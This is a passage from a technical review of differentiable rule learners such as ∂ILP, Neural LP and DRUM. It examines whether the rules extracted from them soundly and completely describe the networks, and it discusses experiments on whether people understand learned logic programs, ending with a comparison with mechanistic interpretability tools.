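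Gradients pass through this calculation, so the formula shapes what the network learns. If the formula wrongly forbids a valid combination, the network can never predict it. But Bortolotti and colleagues found that language models often write formulas close to those of human experts, and that errors in a valid formula may have little effect on the predictions. However, the language model writes the formula from a written description instead of examples, a person supplies the list of variables and their meanings, and the training data label the outputs that the formula constrains. The system therefore trains perception through logic without having to discover the rules or the symbols.

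## Do the extracted rules describe what the network computes?

Training a differentiable rule learner produces a network that makes the predictions, and a list of rules is then read from its weights. Papers often treat the two as one system, reporting the network's accuracy and printing the rules beside it. Anyone who uses the rules to explain a prediction, or to predict the system's output on new data, needs them to match what the network computes.

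Suppose a network predicts which languages people speak, and on any set of facts it predicts exactly what these two rules derive:

    speaks(X,Y) ← bornIn(X,Z), language(Z,Y)
    speaks(X,Y) ← livesIn(X,Z), language(Z,Y)

If the extraction prints only the first rule, the result is sound, because the network also predicts everything the rule derives. It is incomplete, because it misses people who moved to a country. If the extraction prints both rules and a third about countries a person has visited, the result is complete but unsound. In symbols, let R(D) be the facts that the rules derive from a set of facts D, and M(D) the facts that the network predicts from it:

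    sound:     R(D) ⊆ M(D)  for every D
    complete:  M(D) ⊆ R(D)  for every D

Rules with both properties are faithful to the network but may still be false about the world. This use of "complete" differs from the earlier one, which compared a program with the positive examples. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that "fidelity" and "completeness" often refer to agreement with the training data instead of the network. DFOL's final check, which Gao and colleagues call a "soundness filter", similarly tests how often a rule is right about the known facts. The students who checked DRUM's family rules for Sadeghian and colleagues also judged whether the rules were true, which can't show whether DRUM relies on them.

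### What a threshold leaves out

Now suppose the two language rules have weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The network adds up the weights of the rules that derive a fact, and predicts the fact if the total is above 0.5. If we extract only the rules with weights above 0.5, we get just the rule about birth.

The printed rule gives the same yes-or-no answers as this network, since someone who only lives in a country scores 0.45, too low for a yes. But it doesn't explain the scores. Someone born in France scores 1 for French if they live there and 0.55 if they have left, so any ranking depends on a rule that isn't printed.

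With repeated inference, the network and the printed rule can also give different answers. ∂ILP combines old and new conclusions with the probabilistic sum, which would raise 0.45 to 0.70 at the second step. The network would then predict the languages of residents, and the printed rule would be incomplete. Lowering the extraction threshold to 0.4 prints both rules, but they are unsound for the network that takes only one step.

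Many weak rules cause a worse problem, because no threshold on the weights gives a correct description of the network. If ten rules have a weight of 0.1 each and six of them derive a fact, the one-step network scores the fact at 0.6 and predicts it. With a threshold of 0.1 or higher, no rules are printed. With a lower one, all ten are printed, and any one of them can then derive a fact that the network would score at only 0.1. An exact description needs 210 rules, one for each set of six, and each must combine six bodies.

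The extracted program matches what the network computes if each weight ends at 0 or 1, except that the network can take only a limited number of inference steps. In ∂ILP, the weights end close to 0 or 1 when training succeeds on clean tasks.

Some later systems add terms to the loss to make readable rules more likely. ANDRE's terms for variables steer training towards rules of a valid form, and *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Rule Induction* (2022) combines an "interpretability-regularization term" with noise that helps training escape local optima. These terms compete with the prediction loss and don't guarantee that a particular trained network matches the rules extracted from it.

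### Which of the two do papers score?

Evans and Grefenstette's success rates for ∂ILP measure the performance of the network, as do the ranking scores for Neural LP and DRUM. The scores for DFOL and γILP measure the performance of the printed rules. Sharifi and colleagues report ANDRE's predictive performance separately from its recovery of the correct rules. AnyBURL and the search-based learners use the rules themselves to make predictions, so there is no gap between the rules and what is scored.

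A few experiments scored both objects:

| Experiment | Measure | Network | Printed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∂ILP on "even", rerun by Purgał and colleagues | successful runs | 94% | 70% |
| Their system with 50 templates, divisibility by 6 | successful runs | 65% | 60% |
| Florentine families, 150 examples, 20% of labels flipped | accuracy | 98% | 86% |
| pix2rule on new shapes | accuracy | 99% | 55% |
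| NeurRL, average of 13 datasets | accuracy | 89% | 84% |

The program did worse in all five. The difference in accuracy also gives only the minimum disagreement between the network and its rules. If a network is right in 89 per cent of cases and its rules in 84 per cent, they disagree on at least 5 per cent. They could disagree on as many as 27 per cent if they are never wrong on the same case. A small drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the rules explain the network.

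### Why ordinary rules can't match Neural LP

Neural LP adds up the scores of all the paths between two entities, so its predictions can depend on how many paths there are. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, proved that some Neural LP models therefore have no faithful set of ordinary rules. Their counterexample, with clearer names, uses one chain:

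    related(X,Z) ← link(X,Y), link(Y,Z)

The chain has a score of 0.5, and the model predicts a fact if the fact's total score is above 0.75. Given link(a,b) and link(b,d), there is one path from a to d, so related(a,d) scores 0.5 and the model does not predict it. Adding link(a,c) and link(c,d) creates a second path, which raises the score to 1, so the model predicts related(a,d).

A faithful program would have to derive related(a,d) from the four facts but not from the first two. Ordinary rules can't do this, because they allow two variables to stand for the same object. Any derivation from the four facts therefore still works when we replace c with b everywhere. That replacement turns the four facts into the first two, so the program must derive related(a,d) from those as well.

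Soundness is easier to guarantee. If the extraction threshold is at least as high as the model's own cut-off, each extracted rule scores high enough to trigger the prediction alone, and other paths can only raise the score. With a lower extraction threshold, the rules can be unsound.

Tena Cucala and colleagues measured how much a sound extraction misses by training Neural LP on 12 small knowledge graphs, with the two thresholds set equal. The graphs came from FB15k-237, WN18RR and NELL-995, a collection of facts gathered from the web. The extracted rules often derived less than 3 per cent of the facts that the model predicted on the graphs from FB15k-237 and NELL-995, and typically between 5 and 30 per cent on those from WN18RR.

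The main reason is that a chain's score is a product of many weights. In these three-step models the product has seven factors, usually below 0.5, and 0.5⁷ is about 0.008. Few chains can pass a threshold of 0.01 individually, but their combined scores can easily bring a fact above it. Neural LP thus prints the rules that contribute most to its predictions, but most predictions have no printed rule supporting them.

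Tena Cucala and colleagues remedy this by replacing every sum in the model with a maximum. In the resulting system, max-Neural-LP, each prediction comes from its single best path, so the original extraction method is faithful when the two thresholds are equal. They found that max-Neural-LP was about as accurate as Neural LP. However, the best thresholds were typically around 0.00001, which lets in chains with very low scores, so a faithful program may also be very long.

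### Repairing DRUM's rules

DRUM also counts paths. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, illustrate this with a medical model that uses one chain:

    diagnose(X,Y) ← contact(X,Z), diagnose(Z,Y)

Suppose a model gives a score of 1 to the rule that anyone who has been in contact with a flu patient has flu. If it adds this score for each infected contact and its cut-off is 1.5, it diagnoses Alice with flu only if she has been in contact with at least two flu patients. With an extraction threshold of 1.5, no rule is extracted, so her diagnosis is unexplained. With a threshold below 1, the rule is extracted, but it would diagnose anyone with a single infected contact. In tests on 12 knowledge graphs, the standard rules derived less than 7 per cent of DRUM's predictions.

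An exact rule has to require two different people:

    diagnose(X,Y) ← contact(X,V), contact(X,W), V ≠ W,
                    diagnose(V,Y), diagnose(W,Y)

Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that finds all such rules. It computes the total weight of each chain and the number of matches at which that chain alone would exceed the cut-off. It then tries every combination of match counts up to these numbers and prints a rule for each combination whose total exceeds the cut-off.

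For example, suppose that the cut-off is 0.75 and two chains have weights of 0.4 and 0.3. Two matches of the first chain are enough to exceed the cut-off, as are three of the second, so we only need to consider counts of 0 to 2 for the first and 0 to 3 for the second. Seven of these 12 combinations exceed the cut-off, but four of them only add matches to another that already does. The remaining three rules require two matches of the first chain, three of the second, or one of the first and two of the second.

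The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of chains. WN18RR has 11 relations, or 22 with the reversed copies, which gives 506 chains of one or two atoms. Even if two matches were enough for every two-atom chain, there would be more than 10²³⁷ combinations for each head relation. The algorithm proves that an exact description exists, but it is impossible to run in practice on such a model.

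One way around this is to explain only the predictions on a particular set of facts. For each prediction, a second algorithm counts the paths that lead to it and writes a rule requiring those paths, up to the number that matters. The resulting rules are sound on any data and derive all the model's predictions on the given data. Extracting the rules took less than three minutes on each benchmark. But the rules can have many body atoms and may miss predictions on other data.

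The alternative is to restrict the model. DRUM adds up several separate products of relations. A version called SMDRUM keeps only the best path within each product, then adds the results. It can no longer count contacts, but it can still require two different kinds of evidence, such as a fever and one infected contact. Extracting its rules still takes exponential time. MMDRUM also takes the maximum over the products, so each prediction depends on a single chain and exact extraction is fast. It can't express a rule such as

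    citizenOf(X,Y) ← bornIn(X,Y), livesIn(X,Y)

because that requires two separate connections between X and Y. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the four graphs from each source. The last row is a single dataset of family relations.

| Data | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 53.9 | 52.7 | 52.7 |
| NELL-995 | 74.0 | 72.9 | 60.6 |
| WN18RR | 66.7 | 61.0 | 56.7 |
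| Family relations | 89.4 | 90.1 | 93.1 |

Wang and colleagues call the restricted versions competitive. That is fair for FB15k-237 and the family data, but MMDRUM loses ten points on WN18RR. Its low average on NELL-995 comes from one graph, where it scored 32 and DRUM scored 85. The two models scored almost the same on the other three graphs.

### Graph neural networks with exact rules

What an ordinary graph neural network computes can differ much more from any set of rules. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) trained a variant of R-GCN, a standard network for knowledge graphs, and examined its weights. They proved that no ordinary rule was sound for the trained models, even though their accuracy was often high or nearly perfect. This was also true when the missing facts in the data followed from simple rules.

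Negative weights cause this. These networks add up signals from an entity's neighbours, so enough extra neighbours with a negative effect can cancel any prediction. A rule is sound only if the network follows it on every possible set of facts. A network could therefore follow a rule on all realistic data, and the rule would still be unsound if the network failed for an entity with thousands of unusual neighbours. But a user who wants a guarantee can't assume that such data will never occur. When Morris and colleagues set weights near zero to exactly zero during training, the networks had more sound rules but were less accurate.

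Monotonic graph neural networks, which *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs* introduced, avoid the problem by design. Their weights are never negative and their activation functions never decrease, so adding a fact can't remove a prediction. This makes it easy to test whether a rule is sound. Take the rule

    r(X,Y) ← p(X,Y), u(X)

One can check the rule r(X,Y) ← p(X,Y) ∧ u(X) by giving the network only the facts p(a,b) and u(a) and seeing whether it predicts r(a,b). A second test covers the case where X and Y are the same object by giving the network only p(a,a) and u(a) and seeing whether it predicts r(a,a). If the network passes both tests, the rule is sound on all data, because any data that satisfy the rule's body contain a copy of one of these two sets of facts.

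The same property makes exact programs possible. If the network takes the maximum over each entity's neighbours, only a limited number of neighbours can determine its output, so a finite set of tree-shaped rules, which branch outwards from the entities in the head, describes it exactly. Networks that add up the neighbours' signals need rules that can also require objects to be different. *From monotonic graph neural networks to datalog and back* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2026) proves these results for a single round of rule application. It also reports that its networks perform as well as the best existing methods or better, and extracts a complete equivalent program from several of them. *Bridging Max Graph Neural Networks and Datalog with Negation* (Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2024) extends the approach to rules with negation.

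These networks could originally predict a relation only between entities that the data already link. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) removes this limit by adding a scoring function, which computes a score for any pair of entities from their vectors. Exact programs still exist for several types of scoring function, but the paper describes the program for max networks as computable only "in principle". For a network with two layers, vectors of length 50 and nine relations, the formula for the largest rule that must be considered gives about 800,000 body atoms. The experiments tested only rules with one or two body atoms, which gives sound rules but not complete programs.

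The table shows how much monotonicity lowers performance with RESCAL, a common scoring function. WN-hier and WN-sym contain facts added by known rules. Accuracy is measured on test data, and the area under the precision-recall curve on validation data.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, monotonic | Area, ordinary | Area, monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN-hier | 93% | 89% | 0.96 | 0.86 |
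| WN-sym | 96% | 94% | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| From FB15k-237 | 59% | 91% | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| From WN18RR | 92% | 96% | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| From NELL-995 | 59% | 71% | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Morris and colleagues conclude that monotonicity usually does little harm and sometimes helps, perhaps by preventing overfitting. The accuracy figures support this, but they depend on a cut-off chosen on the validation data. The area under the curve, which doesn't require a cut-off, is lower for the monotonic network in every row. The ordinary networks' cut-offs may simply not have suited the test data.

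For the monotonic RESCAL network, 92 per cent of the rules used to build the WN-sym data were sound, as were 60 per cent of those used to build WN-hier. A large number of sound rules can also mean that a network accepts nearly everything. This happened on the NELL-995 data with another scoring function, NAM, for which 970 of the 980 possible one-atom rules were sound. That network therefore found every true fact, but only 52 per cent of its predictions were correct.

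### Networks that average over neighbours

Many graph neural networks average the signals from an entity's neighbours instead of summing them or taking the maximum. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, show that non-negative weights are not enough to make these networks monotonic. For example, a network can predict a property exactly when at least half of an entity's neighbours have some label, so adding neighbours without the label can remove the prediction. No first-order formula can express "at least half".

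Averaging also restricts which simple rules can be sound. One example is the rule that someone who advises a graduate student is a professor. If that person also advises a thousand people who are not graduate students, the average of the "graduate student" label over the advisees is close to zero. For the rule to remain sound, the network must predict "professor" for anyone who advises somebody, whatever the advisee's status. Morris and Horrocks prove that if any rule in a broad class of monotonic rules is sound, so are simpler rules that cover it and check only the entity's own labels and whether it has any neighbour of a given kind.

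The effect was clearest on WN-sym. The averaging network with non-negative weights was 100 per cent accurate on the test data, yet on average it had fewer than one sound rule of this simple form. On data about a university, the restriction to non-negative weights lowered accuracy from 97 to 92 per cent. One of the sound rules had an empty body and so classified everything as a publication, a mistake that was not apparent from the accuracy. Publications have no incoming links in that dataset, and the network had apparently learned to treat the absence of links as enough to classify something as a publication.

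Morris and Horrocks can still give a sound rule for any individual prediction by fully describing the entity's surroundings, including the exact number of neighbours of each kind, so that extra neighbours can't change the average. On the university data, these rules had 25 conditions on average. Most of the correct predictions had a shorter rule, and only 22 out of 1,990 needed the full description.

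## Do people understand these models better than deep networks?

A rule can match a network exactly and still be of little use to a reader, for example if it has 25 conditions. Testing whether people understand a set of rules requires an experiment with people. If they do, those who have seen the rules should be better than those who have not at predicting the system's output, applying what it learned to new cases, or correcting its mistakes.

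In 1988, Donald Michie, an early machine-learning researcher, proposed three levels of machine learning. A weak learner improves its predictions with more data, and a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches its hypothesis to people, who then perform better than people who studied only the training data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that the ultra-strong standard makes explanation something that can be tested empirically.

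People can inspect a learned model without understanding it. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) report that chess experts could read the decision trees that early programs learned for endgames, but had difficulty understanding them because they were so complex. Still, researchers often take it for granted that people understand logical rules better than deep networks. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues write that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language, and Zhang and colleagues reason that learned rules are comprehensible because people can inspect them.

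In recent papers, Sharifi and colleagues conclude that ANDRE is more interpretable than earlier systems, and Gao and colleagues present γILP's rules as interpretable, but neither paper's main text reports a test with readers. The two students who checked DRUM's rules judged only whether the rules were true, which doesn't show whether the students could have used them to predict DRUM's answers.

### Can people use a learned program?

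Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, define a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after studying it briefly. Their first experiment involved 78 cognitive science students in Germany who had all taken a course in Prolog. The students saw a family tree and four small programs that called the target relation *p* instead of giving its real name. One version of the grandparent program began with the rule

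    p(X,Y) ← p1(X,Z), p1(Z,Y)

Two more rules made *p1* true of any father or mother and their child, so *p1* means "parent". It stands in for an invented predicate. Another version left out *p1* and used four rules, one for each combination of father and mother. Some students saw *q1* and *q2* in place of *father* and *mother*. Everyone answered seven questions about each program and suggested a name for *p*. Five of the questions asked whether the relation held between two given people. The table gives average scores out of 7.

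| Program | Students who named it correctly | Their score | Score with a wrong name | Score of all 78 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 | 4.2 |

Students who found the right name scored higher on every program. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that finding the name may have helped students answer the questions, or that working through the questions may have revealed what *p* means. Giving the known relations familiar names helped students, but asking them to name the program before answering did not.

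The invented predicate made little difference overall. It seemed to help only in the hardest condition, where the great-grandparent program without it had eight rules of three atoms each, the names were meaningless and students named the program last. Scores in that condition were about 1.6 points higher with the invented predicate, but chance would produce a difference that large about 9 per cent of the time, and this was one comparison among many.

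Recursion seems to have been a bigger obstacle than length. The ancestor program is short but recursive, and students who misnamed it averaged 3.08 out of 5 on the true-or-false questions, where guessing would average 2.5. The great-grandparent program, the longest of the four, had the highest average. Everyone saw the programs in the same order, with the ancestor program last, so practice and fatigue may account for part of the gap. If recursion does make programs harder to understand, that is a drawback for ∂ILP, which can learn recursive programs that a decision tree cannot.

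Muggleton and colleagues ran the ultra-strong test in a second experiment, with 43 students. They disguised the grandparent relation as a fictitious chemical property, "exothermic", and Metagol learned four rules for it from examples. One group of 22 students first tried to find the rule themselves from the same examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases before seeing Metagol's rules and 5.24 after. Including the successful student's perfect scores would raise these averages only to about 2.0 and 5.3.

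Taking a similar test twice could have helped this group, but the remaining 21 students saw the rules straight away and still averaged 4.33. This is good evidence that a learned program can teach people something they could not work out alone. However, the students already knew Prolog, and the rules were short and correct.

### When explanations make people worse

Ai and colleagues tested explanations of a game strategy using noughts and crosses disguised as the "Island Game", in which a player wins by controlling three territories that are on the same island or have the same resource. Earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, on British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers, had shown no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played well.

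MIPlain, a search-based learner, found rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules depend on how many pairs each player has. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third space is empty. To win in two moves, a player makes a move that leaves them with two pairs and their opponent with none, because the opponent can then block only one pair. To win in three, a player makes a move that gives them exactly one pair, and applies the two-move rule after the opponent blocks it.

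The main comparison used 58 online workers with middling scores on a first test. All practised on example positions and were told which moves were correct. Half also saw explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers had adapted from MIPlain's rules. The explanations improved performance on two-move wins (p = 0.028) and made no clear difference to one-move wins. On three-move wins, people who saw the explanations did worse than those who didn't (p = 0.005). Both groups faced the same positions, so the positions' difficulty can't explain this difference.

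Ai and colleagues account for the pattern with what they call a cognitive window, which sets two conditions. The first limits how complicated a program can be before readers fail to take it in. Ai and colleagues measure complexity by the number of programs of that size that a reader would have to search through:

    mⁿ · p^((1+j)·n)

Here n is the number of rules, m the number of metarules, p the number of basic predicates, and j the most atoms a body can have. For this game m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so each extra rule multiplies the number of programs by 32. Two rules give 1,024 programs, four give about a million, and seven give about 34 billion. The three-move strategy needs seven rules when written out in full. A reader who remembers only part of this strategy may play worse than one who never saw it.

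The other condition is that applying the rule must take less mental effort than solving the problem without it. Ai and colleagues estimate effort by counting the symbols a person would have to keep in mind at each step. A board of nine cells counts as 10, one for the board and one for each cell. Asking for a legal move counts as 12, holding the move with its old and new boards counts as 21, and confirming the answer adds 1, for a total of 34. The one-move rule is to complete a line, which takes players as much effort as finding the winning move themselves, so it doesn't help. Counting pairs does help with two-move wins, because players don't have to imagine each of the opponent's replies.

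This account fits the results, but the experiment does not test it independently. Ai and colleagues estimated the limit (about two rules for the online workers and four for students) from how much of the three-move strategy participants could describe afterwards, then used that limit to explain why the same strategy did harm. The experiment also used only one rule for each level of difficulty.

The written descriptions also cast doubt on how much people understood. Fifteen online workers saw explanations and then described their strategies, but only 2 of their 37 answers about two-move wins stated the strategy well. Explanations may therefore improve people's choices without enabling them to say why a move is good.

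One remedy is to teach a long program in pieces. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught merge sort, which sorts by merging ordered lists, to people with no programming background. Participants who learned merging before sorting understood sorting better than those taught in the reverse order, and some rediscovered the idea of dividing the problem into parts. Those who also saw explanations from machine-learned rules adapted their strategies and performed better.

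Another remedy is to have language models translate programs into plain English, which earlier studies did with hand-written templates. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), which has almost the same title as the 2018 paper, compares people who learned alone with people who read either explanations generated by language models or short explanations by experts. According to its subtitle, the generated explanations "do not yet suffice" for teaching the strategy.

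Researchers wrote the programs in the family experiments by hand, and symbolic search found those in the chemistry, game and sorting experiments, so none came from gradient training. A reader can't tell how a program was found, so a short, correct program from ∂ILP should be as easy to use as the same program from Metagol. But gradient training doesn't guarantee a short program, and the printed rules may not match what the network computes.

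### Two correct programs for "less than"

∂ILP's experiment with pairs of digit pictures shows how much two correct programs can differ for a reader. Here *image1* holds the left digit and *image2* the right one, and the task is to recognise when the left is smaller. The plain program shown earlier defines a helper, *pred2*, that simply means "less than": one number is less than another if the other comes right after it, or if some third number lies between them. Another random start led to

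    target()   ← image2(X), pred1(X)
    pred1(X)   ← succ(Y,X), pred2(X,Y)
    pred2(X,Y) ← succ(Y,X), image1(Y)
    pred2(X,Y) ← succ(Y,X), pred2(Y,Z)

Suppose the left picture shows 2, the right picture shows 4, and the numbers go up to 5. The third rule derives pred2(3,2), because 3 comes after 2 and 2 is the left digit. The fourth rule then derives pred2(4,3) and pred2(5,4). Evans and Grefenstette call this a "ladder" that starts at the left digit and goes up. The second rule makes pred1 true of 3, 4 and 5, and the top rule checks whether the right digit is one of them. If we swap the pictures, the ladder starts at 4 and contains only pred2(5,4), so the answer is no.

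The ladder is harder to follow than the plain program, though only slightly longer. Muggleton and colleagues measure a program's textual complexity by counting every occurrence of a predicate, function or variable, which gives 27 for the plain program and 30 for the ladder. The ladder is harder mainly because *pred2* has no familiar meaning in it. Whether pred2(3,2) is true depends on the left picture, so a reader can't learn what *pred2* means once and then reuse it.

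Its second argument is also redundant, because it is always one less than the first. Removing it, merging the two helpers and choosing better names gives

    target() ← right(X), above(X)
    above(X) ← succ(Y,X), left(Y)
    above(X) ← succ(Y,X), above(Y)

A number is above the left digit if it comes right after that digit, or right after another number above it. This version has a complexity of only 19, so the method behind the ladder is simple. The template allowed a helper with two arguments, and training defined it. Both of ∂ILP's programs fit the labels perfectly, so the loss doesn't favor the readable one.

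### Naming the invented predicates

A descriptive name can save the reader from working through a program step by step. In ∂ILP's program for Fizz, someone who recognises *pred1* as "three more than" can count 0, 3, 6, 9, while anyone else has to trace each step through two helper predicates.

Muggleton and colleagues suggest that when a person can't quickly name a predicate, the system could show examples that satisfy it. This should work for "ancestor", but it would mislead a reader of the ladder program. When the left digit is 0, *pred2* is true of exactly the pairs (1,0), (2,1), (3,2), (4,3) and (5,4). Anyone shown that list would name the predicate "one more than" and miss that it depends on the picture.

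Language models can also propose names for placeholder predicates. According to Gao and colleagues, Gentili and others had a model do this from the rules alone, whereas γILP shows the model pictures of the objects involved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and o3 gave γILP's placeholders the same meanings, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that the meanings are easy to translate. This agreement is useful, but it doesn't show that the names are right or that they help a person.

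A wrong name could do more harm than no name. Some students in the family experiment took "grandparent" for "grandfather" or "grandson", and students who misnamed that program scored 1.5 points lower on average than those who named it correctly. A confident label from a language model might mislead readers in the same way. Ai and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied too heavily on a system even when its explanations were inaccurate.

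### What readers gain, and where it runs out

The best argument for rules is that people can prove things about them and edit them, which they can't do with a table of weights. For example, they can prove that the Fizz program is correct for every multiple of 3, which no test set could establish. Borys and Stepanova edited a program by adding one fact about wood, and the learned rules then covered taller towers.

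Reading the rules can also reveal faults that test scores don't show, such as the circular rules in DFOL's "even" program, or ANDRE's rule for Alzheimer's drugs that only reverses a known answer. A deep network with either fault could have passed the same tests without anyone noticing.

These cases also show that people can print a rule without understanding it. The DFOL paper printed the circular programs and counted the tasks as solved. Checking a rule takes time and some knowledge of logic, and few readers will check a long list.

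Scale is therefore the most serious objection. Even the most productive 1 per cent of AnyBURL's rules for FB15k-237 number about 60,000. If explanations of seven rules can make people worse at a simple game, nobody will understand 60,000 rules as a whole, although someone could still check the few behind a particular answer. ∂ILP's programs are much smaller, but its limit of two atoms per rule body tends to mean more unnamed helper predicates.

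Rules are also harder to understand when they depend on a neural network that interprets images. A rule about image1(X) is only as clear as the network that decides which digit the picture shows, and a system can assign the wrong digit to every picture and still give right answers. Cingillioglu and Russo, for instance, could not work out what an important pix2rule predicate stood for. In such a system, people can read the rules that make up the last step of the calculation, but the earlier steps are as opaque as in any deep network.

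### What ordinary networks now offer

Deep networks are easier to inspect now than when ∂ILP appeared. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) reviews methods for working out what a trained network computes. Older tools, such as saliency maps, mark the parts of an input that influenced the output but don't show how the network used them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look for circuits, small groups of components responsible for a particular behaviour.

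One well-known circuit, the induction head, helps language models continue repeated text. If a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and the word "Aunt" comes up again, the circuit finds the earlier "Aunt", looks at the word after it and makes "Sally" more likely. One could write this as a rule:

    next(B) ← current(A), followed_earlier(A,B)

Researchers propose a description like this after studying the network, then test it by changing the network's internal values and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected. This tests whether the description matches the network, which papers on differentiable rule learners often don't do. But a rule of this kind describes only one tendency among many. The network adds the effect of that tendency to those of other components, so the rule could not replace the network.

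Individual neurons are hard to interpret because networks store more concepts than they have neurons, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders, small networks trained on another network's internal values, are meant to separate these values into features that each stand for one concept. Related tools called transcoders replace a hard-to-read layer with such features. In an example from Sawant and Krejčí, one feature detects "Michael Jordan", another detects "sport", and together they produce "discussion about basketball".

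A network's features, like invented predicates, come without names, and a wrong label for either can mislead readers. Researchers can also change a network's behaviour by adding a "steering vector" to its internal values, which is roughly like editing a rule. Forward chaining derives every consequence of an edited rule from a given set of facts, but researchers have to run tests to find the side effects of steering.

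Small logic programs therefore still have an advantage when they are complete and match the system that makes the predictions. Researchers can apply interpretability methods more widely, including to large language models, which do many things that no rule learner can. However, Sawant and Krejčí aimed to map the available tools and did not formally assess the quality of the studies they reviewed.

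None of this settles whether people understand differentiable rule learners better than deep networks. Muggleton and colleagues compared people who read rules with people who had only examples, and Ai and colleagues compared explanations with unaided practice. A direct test would use a rule learner and a deep network with similar accuracy on the same task. One group of people would get the rules, another would get the best available explanation of the network, and both would try to predict what their system will do, especially on the cases it gets wrong.
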